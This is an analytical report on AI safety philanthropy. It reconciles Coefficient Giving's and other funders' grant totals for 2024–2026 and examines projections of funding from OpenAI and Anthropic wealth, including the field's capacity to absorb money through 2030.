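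Coefficient's figures for its giving across all causes are hard to reconcile. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient would give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities, according to The Next Web's *Coefficient Giving AI safety funding IPO correlation* (2026). If the other $1 billion goes to AI, the total can't include the more than $150 million that Coefficient had already given to biosecurity, or its spending on farm animals. Either the total will exceed $2 billion or the figures refer to money at different stages.

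### Grants made so far in 2026

Coefficient's public database confirms only part of the $1 billion. Manifund checked it against Coefficient's announcements and found three large grants missing:

| Coefficient's 2026 grants, as of November | Amount |
|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund, 75 listed grants | $240.6M |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, 13 listed grants | $46.3M |
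| Resolution, not listed | $160M |
| Redwood Research, not listed | over $70M |
| Tsimerman's institute, not listed | $10M |
| **Total** | **about $527M** |

The listed grants come to $287 million, less than Coefficient committed in August alone. Adding SFF's recommendations and the smaller funders' published grants brings the 2026 total to about $607 million, about a third of the $1.85 billion expected. This total is a minimum because funders have not yet published many of their grants from the second half of the year.

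The average grant has also grown. Coefficient's two funds list 232 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. The 2026 average is $3.3 million for the listed grants and $5.8 million including the three unlisted ones. This gap between years may narrow as Coefficient publishes more small grants, but it also reported that most of its catastrophic risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

Many of these large grants will pay for work in later years. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three. Together they add about $138 million to the commitments for 2026 but provide only about $58 million a year.

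Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is sure of only $108 million of the grant described in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Resolution also plans to pass some of the $108 million on to other researchers, so later estimates could count that money twice.

Coefficient's investments in companies could also cause errors in estimates of AI safety spending. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. If it invests $20 million in an AI security startup this way, the startup can spend the $20 million on security, while the malaria charity owns shares that may be worth more or less than that.

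A broad AI safety total should count the $20 million if it would count a grant for the same work. But a database might list the payment only as a gift to the malaria charity, and a search for AI grants would then miss it. According to the charity's website, Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

### From $63.6 million to $409 million

The published figures for Coefficient rose from $63.6 million in 2024 to $409 million in 2025, or $400 million in the summer version of the Bulletin. The two figures have different scopes. The first selects AI safety grants from the database, while the second adds up two whole funds:

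| Fund | Grants in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund | 189 | $324.3M |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund | 43 | $85.0M |
| **Total** | **232** | **$409.3M** |

The smaller fund covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of its $85 million may support work on pandemics or other dangers. Its total also fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks that autumn, probably because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

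Manifund gives no matching fund totals for 2024, so the best comparison uses Coefficient's own figures of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. They split the apparent rise into three parts:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Published count for 2024 | $63.6M |
| Wider scope and missing grants in 2024 | +$104.4M |
| Growth in Coefficient's own figure | +$183.0M |
| Difference between its own figure and the two funds in 2025 | +$58.0M |
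| **Manifund's figure for 2025** | **$409.0M** |

Real growth in commitments therefore accounts for $183 million (53%) of the $345 million rise. Coefficient's AI commitments roughly doubled, although they increased more than sixfold in the published figures.

Coefficient's funding for technical AI safety grew fastest, from $46 million to $157 million. If its totals include those sums in full, funding for its other AI work grew from $122 million to $194 million. Berger thought Coefficient had spent too slowly on technical research in 2024, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. He described 2025 as a year of catching up. A request for proposals meant to distribute at least $40 million helped bring in far more than that.

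Coefficient's own series may also exclude policy grants, since its description mentions technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and support for people in the field) but not policy. If so, Coefficient's full AI giving was higher in both years than the series shows. The growth rate would still be a fair measure for the work it covers.

### How much the whole field grew

Four funders have figures for both years that use roughly the same method. The table counts Coefficient's AI commitments, Manifund's figure for Longview, and everything SFF and the LTFF gave. Longview's 2024 figure is an upper limit because a staff member described the $60 million as more than double the previous year's amount.

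| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M |
| SFF | $41M | $35M |
| Longview Philanthropy | at most $30M | $60M |
| LTFF | $5M | $1M |
| **Total** | **$244M** | **$447M** |

The total rose by about 83%. This is a much better guide to growth than the increase from $111 million to $566 million, although it leaves out several funders with no 2024 figure.

The $41 million for SFF comes from a chart on its home page. It is about twice the $19.9 million used to calculate SFF's share of the 2024 total, so the lower figure probably omits some of SFF's grants. The chart also shows a rise from $33 million in 2023, so SFF's apparent fall in 2024 was probably at least partly an error.

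Grants made late in the year also make growth in commitments look faster than growth in research. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to Smith. That is about a tenth of Coefficient's commitments for 2025, but Redwood could not have spent much of it before January.

### Why another estimate for 2025 is $220 million

In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Pierre Chuzeville (2026) models future funding from a starting figure of $220 million in 2025, which is 39% of Manifund's total. He describes the scope as "strict AI safety" but doesn't explain in the post how he reached the figure.

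A narrow count can give a similar total. Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety, two-thirds of SFF's grants, and the full figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the LTFF add up to about $212 million. The full total would be somewhat higher, because this count leaves out Longview and Macroscopic, which also funded some AI safety work.

The match shows that scope alone can explain most of the gap, but it doesn't prove that Chuzeville used this method. Doubling the 2024 total of $111 million gives $222 million, which is even closer. Both figures are reasonable for 2025, but comparing Chuzeville's with Manifund's is not a sound way to calculate growth.

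### The largest donor's share

Coefficient supplied 57% of the published total for 2024 and 72% of Manifund's total for 2025. Much of that increase comes from counting more of Coefficient's grants in 2025. Among the four funders counted the same way in both years, its share rose from 69% to 79%. Those percentages are too high for the whole field because they leave out other funders, but the 10-point rise is a better estimate of the change than the 15-point rise between the two totals.

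Manifund forecasts that Coefficient's share will fall to 54% in 2026. This forecast depends on the least reliable figures in the list. If the other funders give only half of the expected $852 million, Coefficient's share will be 70%.

More of the funding also comes from one couple than the number of organisations suggests. SFF's 2026 round recommended $63.1 million, almost twice its 2025 total, but Tallinn's part was $34.1 million, about the same as that 2025 total. Moskovitz supplied the other $29.0 million, so nearly all the growth at SFF came from the fortune that funds most of Coefficient's work. He was also expected to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

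In the summer, the Bulletin noted that nearly all the big funders had been in the field for years. The exception was the OpenAI Foundation, which had still not published its AI safety grants in November. Astralis and the German investor Jan Beckers's programme have since joined the big funders, but together they account for only 6% of the 2026 forecast.

This concentration makes the yearly totals unusually sensitive to how Coefficient classifies its grants. The next table keeps every other funder's 2025 figure the same:

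| What counts for Coefficient | Coefficient | Total for 2025 | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety only | $157M | $314M | 50% |
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund | $324M | $481M | 67% |
| Coefficient's own AI total | $351M | $508M | 69% |
| Both funds, as in the Bulletin | $409M | $566M | 72% |

The highest total is 80% above the lowest. Counting two-thirds of SFF's grants instead of all of them would lower the total by only 2%.

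Coefficient's categories are broad because its strategy is broad. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* divides the work into making AI progress more visible, developing safeguards, and training people and building institutions. This includes career advice and journalism about AI as well as research on controlling models. If Coefficient moved one of these areas to another fund, Manifund's total could fall even though the recipients received the same amount.

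Timing affects the annual totals just as much. If Coefficient had made its August 2026 commitments five months later, $352 million would move from the 2026 forecast to 2027. One reader of Jacco's recount of effective altruism funding thought the 2025 data depended mostly on when organisations published their grants.

Coefficient's staffing also affects when money goes out. Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. He thought that without that hire, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. A sharp rise in grants can therefore come from new hires or simpler approvals, even without richer donors or more good projects in the field.

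One commenter doubted this explanation. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million and pointed out that SFF gave away millions with temporary evaluators. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted money from other donors, some extra spending fell below Coefficient's standard, and staff could not reassess every grantee every few months. He also wanted new staff to plan organisations that don't exist yet and find founders for them, which takes much longer than reviewing applications. His reply explains why available money may not appear in a yearly total, but it doesn't settle whether Coefficient should fund existing groups more quickly.

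### Giving that no list includes

In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures to all causes. Its database generally leaves this money out. If about 35% of it went to AI, as in Coefficient's giving overall, that would be about $70 million. Some of that may be included in Coefficient's total of $351 million, but most of it would be missing from the fund lists that Manifund adds up.

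Longview Philanthropy keeps the reports on its private funds confidential, partly so it can support sensitive projects. Manifund includes money from these funds in Longview's total, but outsiders can't tell how much of the work it supports fits a narrow definition of AI safety.

Gifts made directly by individuals to research groups may not appear anywhere unless the recipient publishes them. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists three such gifts from 2025, worth $1.1 million altogether. Two came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants. If 50 other organisations each received half as much, the gifts would add about $28 million, or 5%, to Manifund's total for 2025.

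Even databases that include small funders are incomplete. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion, but the total had grown to $3.5 billion by November, probably in part because Manifund was still adding older grants and funders.

Announced money can also be missing from the table because it never arrived. The Navigation Fund, the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened and rightly left the money out. The statement is no longer on the foundation's website.

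Recipients' accounts suggest that the funders in Manifund's table provide much of the money for larger organisations. For example, three of them, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, are among the main supporters behind the $30 million announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Unpublished giving in 2025 was therefore more likely tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps a little over $100 million, than several hundred million.

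## Projections to 2030

Extending past growth in AI safety funding to 2030 gives estimates from $0.1 billion to more than $8 billion a year, depending on which past totals the analyst uses. Other forecasts start from donors' wealth, mainly shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that their owners hold for charity or have promised to give away. In one model, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for AI safety from 2028, but the field could use only about $2 billion of it in 2030.

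### Extending past growth

The simplest projection assumes that funding will keep growing at its past average rate. The total rose from $9.1 million in 2017 to $111.2 million in 2024, which is twelvefold in seven years:

**Yearly growth = (111.2 ÷ 9.1)^(1/7) − 1 = 43%**

Six more years at 43% multiply the 2024 total by about 8.5, which gives $950 million for 2030. Other start and end years give very different answers:

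| Start year | Growth to 2024 ($111M) | 2030 | Growth to 2025 ($566M) | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 ($1.75M) | 51% | $1.3B | 69% | $7.8B |
| 2017 ($9.1M) | 43% | $0.95B | 68% | $7.5B |
| 2019 ($40M) | 23% | $0.38B | 56% | $5.1B |
| 2022 ($114M) | −1% | $0.10B | 71% | $8.2B |
| 2024 ($111M) | | | 409% | $1,900B |

The last result is about three times what Americans gave to all charities in 2025. It comes from treating the change from a narrow count to Manifund's broad list as one year of growth, then repeating that growth five times. The other figures in the last column contain the same error, spread over more years.

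An error in the end-year total changes the projection more than an equal percentage error in the start-year total, because it affects both the growth rate and the amount to which that rate is applied. If the true total for 2024 was twice the published one, the 2030 projection based on growth since 2017 rises from $950 million to $3.4 billion. If the true 2017 total was twice the published one, the projection falls to about $520 million.

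A fairer calculation uses a narrow scope and excludes company teams in both the first and last years. On this basis, funding grew from $7.0 million in 2017 to roughly $212 million in 2025, or 53% a year. At that rate, it would reach $1.8 billion in 2030. Using the 2024 total as the end point instead gives $1.2 billion for 2030. Even this range is rough, because the 2017 figure measures spending while the later ones mostly measure commitments.

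Past growth also came in jumps, often when a new donor arrived. An average growth rate can't predict the next jump, so some analysts have looked at who will soon have money to give.

### Ransohoff's $370 billion

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated how much charitable money the two leading AI companies could create. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools in May 2026:

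| Pool | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850B | about $220B |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their 13% stake in a company worth $900B | about $90B |
| Anthropic's staff | An older estimate, scaled up | about $60B |
| **Total** | | **about $370B** |

The founders' line uses their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. It assumes a combined stake of 13%, near the bottom of Ransohoff's estimate of 12% to 18%. The staff line comes from an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that range in proportion to the new valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, so the $60 billion figure is also cautious.

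She then assumed that these donors would want to spend about 10% of the money a year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, they would spend $111 billion a year, which she rounded to about $100 billion. Both figures cover all causes, including health and poverty.

The total depends heavily on company valuations. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) gives the OpenAI Foundation's stake as about $130 billion, its value when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Using that figure would reduce the combined total of the three pools to $280 billion.

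The 10% payout is harder to defend. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Fortune (2026) similarly reported that donor-advised funds pay out about a quarter of the more than $300 billion they hold. But donors get their tax deduction when they contribute to a fund and can then leave the money in it for years.

A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* argued that Ransohoff might be far too optimistic. In the two earlier waves of American wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, despite public campaigns for them to give more. At that rate, Ransohoff's total of $370 billion would lead to $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion in donations a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because those rates apply to private fortunes and much of the total already belongs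 to a foundation. It fits the founders' personal wealth better.

So far the OpenAI Foundation has also spent much less than 10% of its stake a year. Its goal of investing $1 billion in a year is less than 0.5% of a $220 billion stake, and the nearly $200 million it had disbursed by late September 2026 is about 0.1%.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has also predicted about $40 billion a year in new giving. His figure is little help as a check because it essentially restates Ransohoff's calculation, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026).

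### Chuzeville's model of AI safety funding

In July 2026 Chuzeville took a similar set of assets and estimated how much would reach AI safety in the strict sense. He calls the result a scenario rather than a forecast. The calculation has four steps, shown here with example percentages:

1. Take a donor's assets, for instance $100 billion.
2. Multiply by the share that the donor can sell. If that is 60%, $60 billion remains.
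3. Multiply by the yearly payout. At 10%, the donor gives $6 billion a year.
4. Multiply by the share for AI safety. At 25%, the field receives $1.5 billion a year.

Chuzeville also accounts for how much of the money donors move into foundations or other charitable vehicles. In his base case, annual funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays near that level to 2035. Nearly all the growth comes in 2028 because he expects OpenAI and Anthropic shares to become much easier to sell that year.

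The field can't use the money that quickly. Chuzeville estimates that it could responsibly spend $0.92 billion in 2028, about four times the 2025 level, and $14.86 billion in 2035. Steady growth between those figures, about 49% a year, would put capacity at $2.0 billion in 2030. His estimate that about $20 billion would go unused from 2028 to 2032 implies somewhat faster growth at first and a capacity of about $2.3 billion in 2030.

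| Year | New money for AI safety | What the field could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6.84B | $0.92B |
| 2030 | about $6.84B | $2.0B to $2.3B, interpolated |
| 2033 | about $6.84B | At least $6.84B |
| 2035 | about $6.84B | $14.86B |

The base case has only two sources of new money. The OpenAI Foundation holds $221.5 billion and gives $3.17 billion a year to AI safety, or 1.4% of its assets. Anthropic's founders have $78.3 billion to give and provide $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7%. The founders give more from a smaller pool because Chuzeville expects them to donate their money faster, direct a larger share of it to AI safety, or both.

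The 4.7% assumption is demanding. If the founders could sell all the shares they have pledged and gave away 10% a year, as Ransohoff assumed, 47% of their giving would have to go to AI safety. If they could sell only half the shares, the figure would be 94%. Giving away 20% a year would halve both percentages, but few people have given away large fortunes that fast.

In Chuzeville's scenarios, the founders provide about 61% of the money in the low case and 54% in the base case. In the high case, the OpenAI Foundation provides the most, at about 57%. The field's priorities could therefore depend on which company does better, as well as on total funding.

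The $1.85 billion expected in 2026 comes from a Manifund list that has a broader scope than Chuzeville's $0.41 billion for 2027 and consists mostly of existing funders that Chuzeville leaves out, so the lower figure doesn't mean that funding will fall. Adding the two figures to forecast 2027 would count the OpenAI Foundation twice, and possibly also some of Anthropic's donors, whom Longview Philanthropy may already advise.

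The model also omits some other AI wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a nonprofit they have not named. That money could fund AI safety grants through Coefficient or another route.

### After Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, two-thirds more than Ransohoff had used. The founders' pledge of 80% of their stake was worth about $112 billion at the offer price, only about a quarter more than her estimate, because their stake was smaller than she had assumed. The whole stake was worth about $140 billion, or 9.3% of the company rather than 13%.

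An analyst has to check that Chuzeville's $78.3 billion also covers only the pledged 80% before putting the new figure into his model. He reports that one percentage point of founder ownership changes yearly funding by about $326 million. Dividing the founders' $3.68 billion by that amount implies a combined stake of about 11.3%.

If the $78.3 billion is 80% of that stake, Anthropic was worth about $870 billion in the model, close to Ransohoff's $900 billion. If it were the whole stake, the company would have been worth only about $690 billion. The pool is therefore almost certainly the pledged part, and the $112 billion can replace it directly:

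| Founders' line | July 2026 | After the debut |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged shares | $78.3B | $112B |
| Share reaching AI safety each year | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| **Yearly money for AI safety** | **$3.68B** | **$5.26B** |

If the OpenAI Foundation's line stays the same, the yearly total rises from $6.84 billion to about $8.4 billion. Mistakenly using the founders' full $140 billion would give $6.6 billion for their line alone. The higher total would not change spending in 2028, because the field could still use only $0.92 billion.

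More cautious assumptions lower the founders' line a great deal. The next table assumes that they can sell all the pledged shares:

| Yearly payout of the $112B | 10% to AI safety | 25% to AI safety | 50% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $0.2B | $0.4B | $0.8B |
| 5% | $0.6B | $1.4B | $2.8B |
| 10% | $1.1B | $2.8B | $5.6B |

The rerun's $5.26 billion is close to the highest figure. It seems at least as plausible that people who still run a company would pay out 5%, with a quarter of that going to AI safety, which gives $1.4 billion.

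Staff giving could be almost as large as the founders', although it isn't in Chuzeville's headline figure. Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting the founders' pledge, staff pledges with the company's matching shares, and a new public benefit fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't split the 20%, but the stock market price makes a rough split possible:

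| Part of the 20% | Share of the company | Value at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 7.5% | $112B |
| Public benefit fund | 5% | $75B |
| Staff pledges and matching, by subtraction | about 7.5% | about $113B |
| **Total** | **roughly 20%** | **about $300B** |

The staff figure is sensitive to rounding. Staff and matching shares are worth $83 billion if the true total is 18% and $143 billion if it is 22%. Chuzeville's figure for staff was $10.9 billion, or about $19 billion after adjusting for the higher share price, which is less than a quarter of the lower amount. Ransohoff's $60 billion becomes $100 billion after the same adjustment, which falls within that range.

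About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programme. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early employees could get three shares from the company for each one they gave. The programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. If staff and their donor-advised funds paid out a tenth of $113 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year.

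Little of this money can arrive before the middle of 2027, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until that spring. Some could still arrive before 2028, when Chuzeville expected the big increase. Donor-advised funds would delay the money further. If employees put $1 billion into these funds in 2027 and the funds pay out a quarter of what remains each year, charities would receive $250 million in the first year, $188 million in the second and $141 million in the third. An estimate of total funding can include either the original $1 billion or those payments, but including both would count the same money twice.

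Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, told Pollard that people in AI would give faster than earlier donors because they can already see AI's effects. He has a commercial interest in their giving, since Anthropic works with Daffy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expected more urgency, but noted that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

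A fall in share prices could shrink all these pools at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

An 80% fall would cut the updated $8.4 billion to about $1.7 billion. That is still more than Chuzeville thinks the field could use in 2028, so in his model a crash would do more harm in later years. In practice it could do harm sooner. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the field today, also have a lot of money in AI. Donors who have just lost most of their wealth may stop giving for a while.

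### Which pledges name AI safety

None of Anthropic's three large pledges reserves money for AI safety. The founders have promised an amount without naming a cause, and employees choose their own charities. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, so AI safety is a likely choice, but the movement also supports global health and animal welfare. Pollard reported that, after the debut, the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to a savings programme for American children.

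The public benefit fund is the least likely of the three to pay for AI safety. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it will keep AI safety research inside the company because the research has commercial as well as public value. The fund is for other kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example is helping workers harmed by AI.

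The fund's shares are worth about $75 billion. Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone and stays there long enough. If the offer price matched the $1.5 trillion valuation, the first addition would come at a valuation of about $2.25 trillion and could raise the fund's value to nearly $160 billion.

Anthropic owns the fund outright, so putting those shares into it moves them from one part of the company to another. Anthropic's board decides what to pay out, at least until it approves separate rules for the fund. Unlike a foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns, AFP reported. An analyst should therefore count only what the fund has paid to recipients, and will have to rely on Anthropic's own reports for that figure.

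In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without saying when it would spend the money. Only part of the resilience work is AI safety. If the foundation spent the $25 billion over ten years, put half into AI resilience and used half of that for AI safety, the field would receive about $625 million a year.

Chuzeville's base case requires five times as much, or $3.17 billion a year. At that rate, AI safety alone would use up the entire $25 billion in less than eight years and leave nothing for health. The foundation could give more because its stake is much larger, but it has not promised to. Most of its early grantees had little or no connection to AI, according to Vox.

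The pledges that name AI safety, such as Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 and Jan Beckers's €50 million, are two or three orders of magnitude smaller than the stock market fortunes. How much of those fortunes will go to AI safety depends on decisions that most of the new donors have not yet made.

### How much the field could spend well

Donors who choose AI safety still need people and organisations to fund. The amount a field can spend well in a year is its absorptive capacity. Some people in the field think limited capacity will hold back spending for years, while others think large programmes could use billions almost at once.

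The shortage of grantmakers is the best-documented limit. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected that to pass $1 billion soon.

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the career guide 80,000 Hours, likewise warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and was recruiting grantmakers, so these accounts are not fully independent. But grantmakers are also well placed to know what delays grants.

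A rough calculation supports them. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move about $30 million a year. At that rate, 30 to 60 grantmakers could give away $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year, and giving away $6.84 billion in a year would take about 230.

Hiring grantmakers helps only if there are good projects to fund. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had limited its grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to be funded. New organisations need founders, managers and experienced researchers, and finding them takes longer than finding funding.

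A shortage of grantmakers limits the number of grants more than their size. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution equalled about 90 average grants from 2025. If donors are willing to make much larger grants, 60 grantmakers could distribute several billion dollars.

Computing is the easiest way for a research group to use that much. Suppose 100 researchers each run experiments on 1,000 chips at $2 an hour:

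**100 × 1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = $1.75 billion a year**

That is almost twice Chuzeville's limit for 2028, spent by a group smaller than many university departments. Anthropic's safety work probably costs around $1 billion a year already, mostly for computing. Spending this much would be worthwhile only if the researchers had enough good experiments to run, but it wouldn't require thousands of new people.

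Higher pay could also draw senior researchers away from AI companies. Paying 500 of them $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, excluding computing costs. Spending would then grow faster than the amount of research, especially if some of the recruits already worked on safety at their companies.

Some advocates would rather spend billions on films, advertising and political campaigns, because people in those fields already know how to use large budgets. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign cost about $1.1 billion. Such spending could change laws faster than research grants do, but much of the new money can't be used for it. American charities are not allowed to support candidates, and Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. A narrow count of AI safety funding would also exclude most of this spending, so the spending wouldn't be evidence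 that Chuzeville's limit for strict AI safety is too low.

Ransohoff thought American charities could fairly easily absorb another $50 billion a year, since they already spend about $600 billion. She was less sure that these donors would find $50 billion worth of projects they wanted to fund. This doubt applies more strongly to AI safety, because the field is tiny compared with health or education.

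### Testing the $0.92 billion limit

The grants expected in 2026 total $1.85 billion, twice what Chuzeville thinks the field could use in 2028, but his figure uses a stricter definition of AI safety. His figure for 2025 was 39% of Manifund's, and the same share of the grants expected in 2026 would be about $720 million. If half of those grants by value met his definition, they would total about $930 million, and funders would reach his 2028 limit in 2026.

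Recipients also take time to spend grants. If they spend each year's grants evenly over two years, strict spending in 2026 is about $470 million, which is half of that year's $720 million plus half of the $220 million from 2025. Spending would then have to grow by 40% a year to reach $920 million in 2028. That rate is close to the 43% average from 2017 to 2024, so Chuzeville's limit looks like a continuation of past growth rather than a ceiling for the field.

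Existing funders will use some of that capacity too. Chuzeville compares the $0.92 billion with all strict AI safety funding in 2025, so that figure seems to be a limit for the whole field. If Coefficient and the others keep giving about $720 million a year, the new donors could add only $200 million in 2028 before reaching that limit. Unused money would then accumulate faster than in his model.

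This test depends on the 2026 forecast of $1.85 billion being right, and by November funders had documented only about $607 million of that. If the same 39% share counts as strict AI safety, those grants come to about $240 million, hardly more than in 2025. If most of the remaining grants appear, and groups like Resolution hire and spend as planned, $0.92 billion will probably be too low for 2028.
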